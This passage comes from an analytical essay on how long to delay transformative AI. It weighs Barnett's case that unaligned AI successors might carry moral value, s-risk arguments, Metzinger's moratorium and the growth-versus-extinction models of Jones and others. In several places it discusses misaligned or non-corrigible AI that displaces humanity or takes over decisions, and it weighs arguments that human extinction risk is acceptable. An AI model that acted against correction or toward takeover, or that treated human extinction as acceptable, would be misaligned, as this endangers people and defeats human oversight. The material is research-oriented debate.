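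Barnett answered that each new human generation also forms its values anew. He argued that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, so utilitarians can't count on future humans to share it. The researcher replied that he has far more background in common with future humans than with AI, so he expects future humans' values to be closer to his.

Barnett doubts that AI systems' values would be drawn at random. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so even unaligned ones should pick up human moral concepts. He also thinks humans set a low utilitarian standard for AI systems to meet. Few people are total utilitarians, and many hold preferences that conflict with the total view, such as wanting to keep land wild when it could hold datacentres full of happy minds. Humans also run factory farms. AI systems could easily care less about utilitarian aims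 than humans do, but they could also care more.

This defence has a gap, because b describes what happens if AI has destroyed or displaced humanity, while Barnett's argument is about the unaligned AI he expects by default. He compares that AI to an employee who doesn't share the employer's goals but is docile and fits into the surrounding culture. He also expects unaligned systems to seek legal rights and trade with humans instead of seizing power. This may be a reasonable forecast of how AI will usually turn out, but systems that would destroy or displace humanity are unlikely to resemble the docile employee. The better behaved Barnett expects typical AI systems to be, the less we can infer from them about the systems that would remain after a catastrophe.

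Another critic of the essay argued that most long-run value will come from people or machines that deliberately try to create good lives, because they could produce far more welfare from a given amount of computing power than ordinary economic activity would. He expected thoughtful humans to converge on something close to his own ideals. He guessed that a future run by other humans would be 5 to 20 times less valuable than one that followed those ideals, and a future run by unaligned AI 20 to 100 times less valuable. AI successors would then produce a quarter of the value that humans would if we pair the two low guesses, or a fifth if we pair the two high ones. In the example, this puts b between 1 and 1.25, and the best delay is 28 or 29 years. Barnett found the mechanism underspecified. He doesn't believe in objective moral truths, so he has less faith than the critic in where human reflection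 would lead.

### Doubts about machine consciousness

Barnett's evidence that AI systems could be conscious is indirect. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out that many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness has evolved more than once, it is probably not a rare accident. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness through kinds of information processing that sophisticated machines might share.

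The researcher with the toy model pointed out that an animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and that pleasure and pain may have evolved to meet that need. In current AI training, by contrast, a separate process measures the system's errors and adjusts it, and the system never experiences that measurement. He put the chance that some explanation of this kind is right at roughly 20%, but admitted that he had made the number up. The example of the octopus doesn't reduce this doubt, because an octopus also learns and acts with one nervous system.

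Barnett replies that doubt about whether AI systems are conscious can't settle the matter, because they might also be more conscious than humans or produce more welfare from the same resources. In the model, if AI successors have a 70% chance of being conscious and would match the good outcome if they were, the expected value of b is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and the best delay is 20 years. To raise the expected value back to 5, they would have to produce about 7.1 units a year if conscious, about 40% more than the good outcome. That could happen, but Barnett gives no particular reason to expect it.

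### Small reductions in risk against a few years of delay

Some critics accept that Barnett's premises might be true but still want to wait. Emre Kaplan, replying to Barnett, argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible, so humanity should learn more before making them. Raising the chance of utopia rather than mediocrity by 2 percent seemed to him far more important than reaching utopia ten years sooner.

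In the example, if mediocrity means b = 2.5 and the 2 percent is in percentage points, the improvement is worth about 50 units over 1,000 years, while ten years of delay lose about 35. On these numbers Kaplan is right by a modest margin, which would be far larger if civilisation lasted for millions of years. Barnett objected that the same caution would have delayed the industrial revolution. Another participant answered that people in the eighteenth century couldn't have made much use of the extra time, but if they could have, some caution might have been right even though things turned out well.

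Barnett's deeper objection is that nobody knows whether delay would make the outcome better or worse. It might prevent a bad AI takeover, or it might entrench human values that are worse than the ones AI would have had. He doesn't want to commit the world to a pause on the strength of a 51% chance that it helps and a 49% chance that it harms, because such judgements could easily reverse. He would rather base the decision on effects that people can estimate, such as deaths during the pause.

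This way out is harder for a strict utilitarian, because under expected utility theory people should act on a 51% chance if the stakes on both sides are equal and large enough, however uncomfortable that is. Barnett can reply that his probabilities are too vague to support even a 51% judgement, but then his position depends on how to handle imprecise probabilities and not on utilitarianism alone. He also rejects any morality in which everyone now alive counts for almost nothing compared with vast numbers of possible people.

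A commenter on *A reflection on the posts I have written*, a later post by Barnett, suggested that even if AI systems are going to inherit the world, people could first study how to give them cooperative instincts or how to avoid releasing them into a conflict with one another. In the model, this work raises b instead of lowering p. Starting from b = 2.5, a year of delay loses 3.5 units. With a 20% chance that AI takes over and 1,000 years remaining, the year makes up for this loss if it raises b by 0.0175, or 0.7%.

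This reply doesn't depend on favoring humans, and it is probably the hardest one for Barnett to answer on his own premises. He concedes that a short pause might bring some benefits if it came with a guaranteed method for improving AI and had no other downsides. But he doubts that people would use the time well. He estimates that a ten-year setback to medicine could cause about a billion deaths, and enforcing a pause might require extensive surveillance and state control. These are serious objections, but they are to particular ways of pausing and would apply whether or not AI systems have welfare.

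### Partiality towards the human species

Barnett suspects that many advocates of delay are moved less by utilitarian reasoning than by attachment to humanity as a species. He thinks it makes more sense to be partial to actual people than to the species. Unless medicine improves dramatically, everyone now alive will die anyway and other beings will take their place. Death by AI would be terrible for its victims, but he isn't sure that AI successors would be much worse than human ones from an impartial standpoint.

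Several readers readily accepted the charge. One said he simply values human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that the living have obligations to past and future generations and have no right to hand their descendants' influence to machines. Another commenter observed that someone can reject species membership as a moral criterion and still care about what kind of successors humanity has. Barnett replies that caring about the species more than its members resembles a nationalism that puts the nation above its citizens. The comparison works against someone who would sacrifice almost any number of living people for the species, but not against someone who gives its survival some weight among other things.

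One critic accused Barnett of shifting between the reasonable claim that AI systems deserve moral concern and the monstrous claim that human extinction would be fine if the replacements were happier. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett denies the second claim. He says extinction would be a devastating tragedy because eight billion people would die, but it would not destroy all future value. He argues that people who would accept billions of early deaths to protect possible future humans are the ones who undervalue human life.

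Survey evidence for his diagnosis is mixed. A commenter on the same post reported that the EA Survey asked effective altruists whether most expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Overall, 22.2% agreed and about 47% disagreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed. The people most worried about AI are more inclined than others to think that digital minds matter, although they may not expect unaligned ones to have good lives.

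Even moderate partiality can affect the timing. Suppose AI successors would have as much welfare as there would be in the good outcome, but someone counts their welfare at 80% because they are not human. For that person, b is 4 and the best delay in the example is 16 years. If they count it at 50%, the best delay is 24 years.

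## The case for delay when the world after AI may hold more suffering than happiness

Barnett raises b, the welfare per year if AI goes badly, by supposing that the machines replacing humanity might have good lives. But b could also be negative, because those machines might have miserable lives, or humans might survive under a government so cruel that extinction would have been better for them.

The table keeps the present flow at 1, the good outcome at 5 and the initial catastrophe probability at 20%. In the two columns on delay, that probability again falls by a tenth of its current value each year.

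| Welfare per year if AI goes badly (b) | Break-even risk | Expected flow if AI launches now | Best delay, 1,000 years remaining | Best delay, 40 years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 | 31 years | 2 years |
| −5 | 40% | 3 | 37 years | 8 years |
| −20 | 16% | 0 | 46 years | 15 years |

The break-even risk falls because the gap between the good and bad outcomes grows from 5 to 10 to 25. At b = −20, a 20% risk is above break-even, so launching now is worse than never launching. But launching after 46 years yields about 4,779 units over 1,000 years, compared with 1,000 for never launching. Even an outcome this bad lengthens the best delay by only half, because steady safety progress soon makes it unlikely. The loss from launching immediately grows much faster, from 839 units when b is 0 to 4,779 when b is −20.

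Because b is an average over catastrophes, it can be −20 even if nine in ten end in extinction, worth zero, and the tenth produces a world at −200. On the person-affecting view, however, the suffering of digital minds that don't exist yet doesn't count, so b is negative only if AI makes the lives of people now living worse than death.

### Where so much suffering could come from

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) discusses suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Its example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. That future would still have ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. An s-risk therefore doesn't have to make b negative, which would require the suffering to outweigh the happiness in the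 same future.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of large projects, suffering that powerful beings inflict on purpose, and suffering that arises without anyone's involvement. An AI indifferent to suffering might cause the first kind by running fleets of worker robots or by simulating the Earth's past for research. If the robots or simulated creatures could suffer, the AI would accept their suffering for even a slight benefit to its goals. Deliberate cruelty could come from a dangerous ideology that wins power, or from a faction that threatens to torture minds to extort concessions from a more compassionate opponent. Wild animals already suffer without human involvement, and settlers could spread that suffering to other planets.

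Factory farming shows that a society can cause suffering in this way without wanting to. Most people would prefer animals not to suffer, but Althaus and Gloor judge that technology has so far made things worse for animals. They also stress that many different routes lead to vast suffering. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 9.6%. But they admit that the same accidents could produce happy minds, and the same arithmetic then gives a 9.6% chance of great happiness by accident. They answer that far more arrangements of matter would involve severe suffering than would be highly valuable. That may be true, but an AI wouldn't choose arrangements at random, so counting them is weak evidence about what it would build.

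Althaus and Gloor still expect future happiness to exceed future suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they reject the ratio of a million to one that some effective altruists had suggested to them. They are also less confident that the median future is positive, because a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of happiness account for most of the expected total. So to get a negative expected flow after AI, one has to forecast a worse future than they do or give suffering more weight than happiness.

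### Giving suffering more weight than happiness

Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Suppose each year of the present world contains 2 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and each year after AI is expected to contain 10 of happiness and 6 of suffering.

| Weight on suffering | Present flow | Expected flow after AI | Effect of a year's delay |
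|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | loses 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | loses 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | gains 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −8 | gains 7 |

The facts are the same in every row. The verdict changes when suffering is weighted 1.6 times as heavily as happiness, because AI adds 8 units of happiness and 5 units of suffering, and 8/5 is 1.6. Two people who agree on every forecast about AI could therefore still disagree about whether to hurry, because they weigh suffering differently.

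The comparison is with the present, not with an empty world, and this matters. Suppose AI simply made everything ten times larger, with 20 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The verdict would then change at a weight of 2 on suffering, which is also where the present flow turns negative. Whether someone should welcome or dread this expansion therefore depends on whether they think the present world is good on balance.

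Some philosophers doubt that any amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* reports an argument that we need not represent every harm by a finite negative number. If torture had infinite negative value, the two-period model could not rank the two options, because launching AI and refraining from it both carry some chance of torture. It would then make sense to choose the option that makes torture less likely, and the size of g would not matter.

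### Delay without any safety progress

A negative expected flow after AI favours delay even if nobody learns anything by waiting. If the catastrophe probability stays at 20% forever and b, the flow after a catastrophe, is −30, the expected flow after AI is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2. Each year of delay then replaces a year at −2 with a year at 1, a gain of 3 units. By the sign rule, delay is better whenever the expected flow after AI is below 1, and the best choice is then never to launch.

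If the end date moves too, as in Ord's argument, delay postpones the suffering without shortening it, and each year gains only 1 unit.

Delay of this kind also achieves little compared with improving the outcome. With 1,000 years remaining, lowering the chance of the bad outcome by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 35 × 1,000 = 350 units, as much as about 117 years of delay. This helps to explain why the people who worry most about suffering don't simply campaign against such a future. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, expects space colonisation to increase total suffering, but recommends making an intergalactic future better without opposing other people's dreams of one. Althaus and Gloor likewise want to cooperate with people trying to prevent extinction.

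Tomasik does favour slower AI, but for a different reason. He thinks more time would improve what people build. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), he argues that developers in a hurry are less likely to include safeguards against simulations that suffer. He asks readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had come close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but without the centuries of moral and political learning that came from waiting. In the model, this kind of delay raises b as well as lowering p.

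Tomasik takes several objections to delay seriously. Conditions are fairly good now, and a new cold war could make them worse. Faster growth might encourage trade and tolerance, and slower growth might cause wars that set off an AI arms race. Slowing down only the most thoughtful developers would be counterproductive, since it would make them less likely to win the race. Tomasik is less troubled that the United States might slow down while China did not, partly because he thought China could catch up with American levels of humane concern in a few decades. That reason does not hold if transformative AI arrives before then.

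Even successful safety research could make matters worse for someone who gives great weight to suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that measures against one risk may increase another. Suppose the research cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 15% but creates a 1% chance that a badly designed AI keeps people alive in misery, valued at −40. The good outcome is now 84% likely, and the expected flow is 0.84 × 5 − 0.01 × 40 = 3.8, down from 4.

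### Metzinger's moratorium on artificial suffering

To prevent suffering in conscious machines, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls in *Artificial Suffering* for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. The ban could be ended early, refined or extended beyond 2050, depending on ongoing research and risk assessment.

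Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons, and that conscious machines might add to it dramatically and irrevocably. Biological evolution has already caused one "explosion" of suffering, and conscious machines could cause a second. Nobody can calculate this risk, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to computers as well as brains. Metzinger concludes that taking the risk would be unethical, and that anyone who agrees should also want to reduce our ignorance about consciousness and suffering.

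To start that work, he proposes four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and be capable of states that it wants to end. The fourth condition, which he calls transparency, is that the system can't experience its self-model as a model, so it experiences a pain in the model as its own. If engineers could block any one of these conditions, the machine would not suffer. For instance, they might build a conscious machine that identifies with bare awareness and never with its own frustrated preferences.

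*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) questions whether a machine could keep the useful function of pain without the suffering. If it couldn't, conscious machines that don't suffer may be less useful than ones that do. Metzinger fears that companies would find machines that suffer attractive, because a machine might learn faster if it can't switch its suffering off.

His proposal would allow transformative AI that isn't conscious, such as a system that cured diseases or did scientific research, so the moratorium could delay far fewer benefits than a general pause. But how much it bans depends heavily on the word "knowingly". If developers think their next system has a small chance of being conscious, the ban would seem to cover it, and might cover much of the most advanced AI. Developers who sincerely think there is no chance could carry on. The lack of a theory of consciousness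 is a reason for the ban, but it also makes it hard to say what the ban forbids.

Metzinger also departs from the expected-utility comparison by holding that people shouldn't take a risk they can't calculate. A defender of expected utility would assign the risk a rough probability anyway. That may not help the case against his ban much, because a 1% chance of a world at −500 cancels a 99% chance of a world at 5. But the happiness of conscious machines is just as hard to calculate as their suffering, so ignorance alone can't justify the ban, which also depends heavily on giving priority to preventing suffering.

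*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound as formulated and says it rests on a category error. It describes him as arguing that conscious artefacts would bring about an explosion of human-like suffering. But Metzinger claims only that nobody can rule such an explosion out, and he expects that machine suffering could be very unlike ours. Showing that machines can't suffer as humans do would therefore not refute him.

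In an open review on the publishing platform Qeios (2024), a reviewer of that paper objected that Metzinger's argument would also require a massive decrease in the human population. The objection has some force, because Metzinger assumes that almost all conscious humans have the kind of self-model that produces more suffering than joy over a lifetime. His argument is about creating new sufferers, so it wouldn't justify killing anyone. But it seems to count against having children, and he would need to explain why creating a machine that might suffer is worse than creating a person who, by his own account, probably will.

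Metzinger himself raises the most awkward difficulty, which is that research into suffering may be what first creates it in a machine. A precise theory of suffering would also help malevolent people cause it. Tomasik, who also thinks that advancing artificial consciousness does net harm, suggests putting the effort into philosophy instead of building software minds.

### If the present world is already worse than nothing

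As noted in the discussion of Ord's argument, the suffering of farmed animals might make the present flow negative. Moorhouse and MacAskill write in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries.

Concern for suffering can also favor launching AI sooner, if the present world already holds more suffering than happiness. Suppose human lives contribute 1 unit a year and farmed animals −3, so that u₀ is −2. If extinction ended both, b would be 0, and the break-even formula would give (5 + 2)/5 = 140%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, launching AI would be better than never launching it even if it were certain to kill everyone. At a 20% risk, each year of delay would lose 6 units instead of 3.

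This result depends on what a catastrophe does to wild animals. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* suggests that animals probably dominate the value of today's world, that their average welfare is probably negative, and that humans plausibly improve matters by reducing the number of wild ones. Suppose wild animals contribute −7 a year with humans around and −10 without them. The present flow is then −9, and it would fall to −10 if only humans died out, so extinction is worse after all. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* adds that whatever wiped out humanity would probably devastate ecosystems too. If it left no animals either, b would return to zero.

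How much farmed animals should count is also open to doubt. *Weighing Animal Worth* (Kaufman, 2023) responds to an estimate that total welfare is probably negative and falling. That estimate used weights from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which roughly equate one human with 3 chickens, 11 carp or 32 shrimp. Kaufman found that total welfare would be about flat over time if the animal weights were three times lower, and rising if they were ten times lower. He suspects that people who choose to study how much animals matter tend to care about them already. One of Rethink Priorities' leaders replied that he had begun by valuing a human year at about 300 chicken years and had moved to about 3 after reading the research.

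Judgements about pain matter as much as judgements about species. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* cuts an estimate of the intensity of "disabling" pain to a tenth of its earlier value, and acknowledges that fairly small changes of this kind could turn farmed animals' lives from negative to positive. All this uncertainty makes it seem rash to claim confidently that the world is worse than nothing, or that it is better. If u₀ has an even chance of being −2 or 1, its expected value is −0.5, and an expected-utility maximiser would still rank a painless end to all life above the status quo.

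A reply based on rights does not depend on whether suffering outweighs happiness. Killing eight billion people violates their rights even if the world then contains less suffering, and so, arguably, does exposing them to a large risk without their consent. A researcher on the Rethink Priorities project told Kaufman that if only welfare matters, the results will probably favour animals, and that changing them substantially requires other considerations, such as rights or partiality. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, similarly denies that people should always maximise the good by whatever means. Rights can rule out a reckless launch, but a ban on imposing any risk would also forbid ordinary driving, so the argument needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Rights also do not show that the present world is good, so the case for changing it by permissible means remains.

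Althaus and Gloor address moral uncertainty with a moral parliament, in which each moral view gets seats in proportion to how plausible it seems. Under averaging, by contrast, a minority view can decide the result if its numbers are extreme enough. Suppose someone gives 30% credence to a view on which the present flow is −2, and 70% to a view on which it is 1. The average is 0.1. If the flow were −10 on the pessimistic view, the average would drop to −2.3. In a parliament, that view would still have only 30% of the seats. Its delegates could bargain for an end to factory farming, which many other views also support, but could hardly win a vote for extinction.

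Another reason to prefer survival is that it keeps open the option of reforming farms. Suppose the flow stays at −2 for 50 years, after which humanity either reaches 5 for the remaining 950 years or continues at −2. Survival then beats extinction if the chance of reform is above about 30%. Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a review of a book on whether humans should die out, considers the idea that people should stay to repair the damage, but observes that they have been more eager to cause it than to repair it. The option is worth little if nobody would use it, and less if AI permanently protected today's farming industry.

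### How good surviving futures would be

Many possible futures fall between misery and the best possible world, with humanity surviving but achieving only a small part of what it could. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If F were −10%, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%, raising S from 80% to 100% would lower the expected value of the future from −8% to −10%. MacAskill mostly sets such net-negative futures aside, though he thinks s-risks might be the top priority under some values.

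He puts S above 80% and F below 10%. If S were 80% and F were 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72%. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low value of F by listing mistakes that a rich and free society might not notice, such as mistreating digital minds, misunderstanding what makes a life go well, or tolerating suffering that should weigh very heavily. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is about 3%, even though each factor averages 50%.

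A future with a low F could still be better than the present. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000 units a year, an ordinary surviving future 100, the present 1 and extinction 0. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, a year of delay loses 79 expected units. With 1,000 years remaining, the delay makes up for this loss if it raises the value of surviving futures by about 0.1 units a year, or 0.01% of the best feasible value.

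That is a very small improvement, but time alone might not bring it about. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against making surviving futures the priority is that people may be unable to improve them reliably. Digital minds illustrate the difficulty. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, while respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody had a vision of a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings, and that he had "no clue" what one would look like.

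## Charles Jones's model of faster growth against the risk of extinction

In the two-period model, the risk worth taking depends mostly on how much better life would be after AI, and the examples so far have assumed it would be five times better. Economists can estimate this from how people trade money against danger. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, did so in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where he calculates how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting in return for much faster growth. Barnett's one-in-three threshold relies on this model, but Jones's own limits on acceptable risk range from about 2% to about 95%. He shows which assumptions change the answer rather than recommending whether to shut AI down.

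### How long to run the AI

Jones imagines a planner who switches on an AI and chooses how many years, T, to let it run. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year carries a probability δ that everyone dies. (In Jones's notation, g is a growth rate and not the welfare flow of the two-period model.) If consumption starts at c₀, it ends at c = c₀ × e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep things simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume c every year for ever. Expected welfare is:

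e^(−δT) × u(c) × N/ρ

Here u(c) is the utility a person gets from a year at consumption c, N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate. Death counts as zero. Because N/ρ multiplies everything, the best T in this version doesn't depend on how many people the planner counts or how heavily the planner discounts the future.

Running the AI a little longer adds to the danger at the rate δ, and a catastrophe would lose u(c). It also raises consumption at the rate g × c, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c). The planner should stop when the loss, δ × u(c), has caught up with the gain, g × c × u′(c), which happens when:

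u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a typical American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. The AI is therefore worth switching on only if g/δ is above 6. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, until switching on the AI is no longer worth the risk.

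In Jones's main example, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a number he describes as "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature).

With a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If consumption starts at 1, utility and the value of a year of life both equal 6 + ln c. This value reaches 10 when ln c is 4, after consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10% growth, this takes 4/0.1 = 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

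With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. This takes only 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4.4%. Both calculations agree with Jones's results, which also cover a curvature of 3:

| Curvature | Final consumption (start = 1) | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.60 | 40.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
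| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5, and the planner never switches the AI on at any of these curvatures. With logarithmic utility, one extra percentage point of risk therefore moves the planner from running the AI for 40 years to never using it, and that difference is well within the range of disagreement about AI.

Poorer people should be willing to accept a higher risk of extinction. Someone with the same utility function (curvature 2) but half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would want the AI switched on at a yearly risk of up to 4%. Jones calibrates the model to the United States, so a planner for the whole world, where average consumption is lower, would accept more risk than his table shows.

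### Why high consumption is worth so little

When curvature is above 1, utility has a ceiling. The average American today has a utility of 6 on Jones's scale. With a curvature of 2, no amount of consumption can raise that above 7, and with a curvature of 3 the ceiling is 6.5.

This limits the good outcome in the two-period model. If AI only makes people richer and the curvature is 2, the good outcome is at most 7/6 as good as the present. The break-even risk, measured against a present that never improves, is then at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. With a curvature of 3, it is at most 8%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but it rises so slowly that consumption would have to grow 26-billion-fold to make lives five times better than today's. The fivefold gain in the earlier examples therefore can't come from consumption alone on any plausible version of this model. It would have to come from longer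 lives, more people, or something that Jones's utility function leaves out.

It may leave out new products. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, mentions Philip Trammell's point that somebody with unlimited wealth today can probably live better than somebody with unlimited wealth could a thousand years ago, because there are better medicines and more things to buy. If AI keeps inventing such things, the ceiling might rise. This is a good reason not to take a limit of 14% too literally, though nobody has measured how fast the ceiling moves.

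Jones also finds a curvature of 1 or less unappealing, because it implies that a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Economists mostly work with a curvature above 1.

### What changes if people live longer

Jones's richer model drops the yearly danger. AI now carries a single risk of extinction at launch, after which consumption grows faster and people may also die less often. The planner either launches the AI or never does, so the highest tolerable risk is a break-even risk:

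1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with successful AI)

With a curvature of 2, welfare over all future years is proportional to:

7/r − 1/(r + g)

In this formula, r is the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets the death rate at 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1%, so r is 2%. Without AI, consumption grows at 2%, and welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342, and the planner would accept a risk of up to about 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, r falls to 1.5%, welfare rises to 458, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 29%.

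The two benefits are so different because faster growth can only shrink the formula's second term, which was never more than 25 out of 350, while lower mortality enlarges the first term by giving people more years to enjoy everything they already have. In Jones's words, mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Lowering r from 2% to 1.5% multiplies the first term by 4/3, which by itself would justify a 25% risk of extinction, even for people so rich that more money wouldn't matter to them.

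He gives limits for several cases, including a singularity, by which he means that consumption becomes infinite as soon as the AI is launched.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk by about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by about 24. The case for hurrying therefore depends far more on medicine than on wealth, unless curvature is close to 1. It also assumes that an extra year is worth as much to someone aged 150 as to someone aged 50, an assumption that Bostrom's 2026 paper relaxes.

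These limits fit two moral views. A planner who discounts the future at 2% and counts new people born at 1% a year gets the same r as one who discounts at 1% and counts only people alive today. Barnett could therefore apply the model to only the people alive today, though Jones describes his planner as a utilitarian who counts everyone.

Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk if AI doesn't reduce mortality, but raises it if AI does. For a singularity at a curvature of 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without any improvement in mortality, since extinction would destroy more. If AI halves mortality, the limit rises to 91%, which Jones calls the surprise of the exercise.

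The 91% figure depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed. Lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever, which over a long enough future is worth almost any risk. He argues that this faster growth isn't essential, and gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. A utilitarian would then accept a risk of up to 50%, which is still very large but well below 91%. If the planet, or wherever people live later, can support only a limited number at once, longer lives would mean fewer births, and on the total view there might be no gain at all. People already alive would still gain, so Jones's point about longevity is more secure on the person-affecting view.

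Jones also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower limits on acceptable risk. He adds that delaying AI may be best while its risk can still be reduced, and that his calculations apply once the risk can't be reduced further.

### Ordinary growth and a pause for safety

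In Jones's simple model, the economy does not grow while the AI is off. Houlden lets it grow at 2% a year, with the danger spread over the years in which the AI runs. For a planner with nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, this change cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. If the curvature of utility is 2, the planner no longer switches the AI on. People who will be richer anyway gain less from becoming rich quickly, and only growth beyond the ordinary 2% counts as a benefit of AI. If AI brings 30% growth, ordinary growth makes much less difference.

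Houlden then adds a six-month pause before launch. AI would raise growth to 30% and carry a yearly risk of 1%, which the pause lowers to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In his results, the pause helps only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When it does harm, it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

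A pause for safety does least for the most cautious planner because that planner would run the AI only briefly. By Jones's simple rule, a planner with logarithmic utility facing these numbers would run it for 80 years, at a total risk of 55%. A planner with a utility curvature of 2 would stop after five years, at a risk of 5%. Lowering the yearly risk by a tenth would cut the total risk by about four percentage points in the first case and half a point in the second.

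Houlden also looks for the best length of pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. Binder's 2021 model finds a best delay from a similar assumption. In Houlden's original results, the best pauses included one of 5 years, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. For planners with high curvature, the best choice in those results was not to pause.

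That last result was wrong because, as Houlden reported in August 2025, his code had found local optima instead of global ones. A short pause can lower welfare even when a much longer one would raise it, so a search that only tries small changes can wrongly settle on no pause. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in two more cases, apparently the curvatures of 2 and 3. So his six-month results don't give cautious planners a general reason to avoid pausing, since six months may be too short.

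Houlden asks readers not to take his numbers too literally. He doubts that a pause would make AI safer unless people also invested in safety, and his model leaves out what people might learn about the danger during a pause.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones's richer model has only one moment of danger. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026, first circulated in 2025) also consider AI that becomes lethal later. They define transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and they expect such machines to take over the important decisions. If the AI's goals match human interests and it keeps correcting them as it learns, they call the result cornucopia. If its goals are wrong from the start, they assume that people die at once. They assume that people die later if the AI starts with good goals but is "non-corrigible", meaning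 that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change.

They measure consumption, C, as a multiple of subsistence, and set utility at:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

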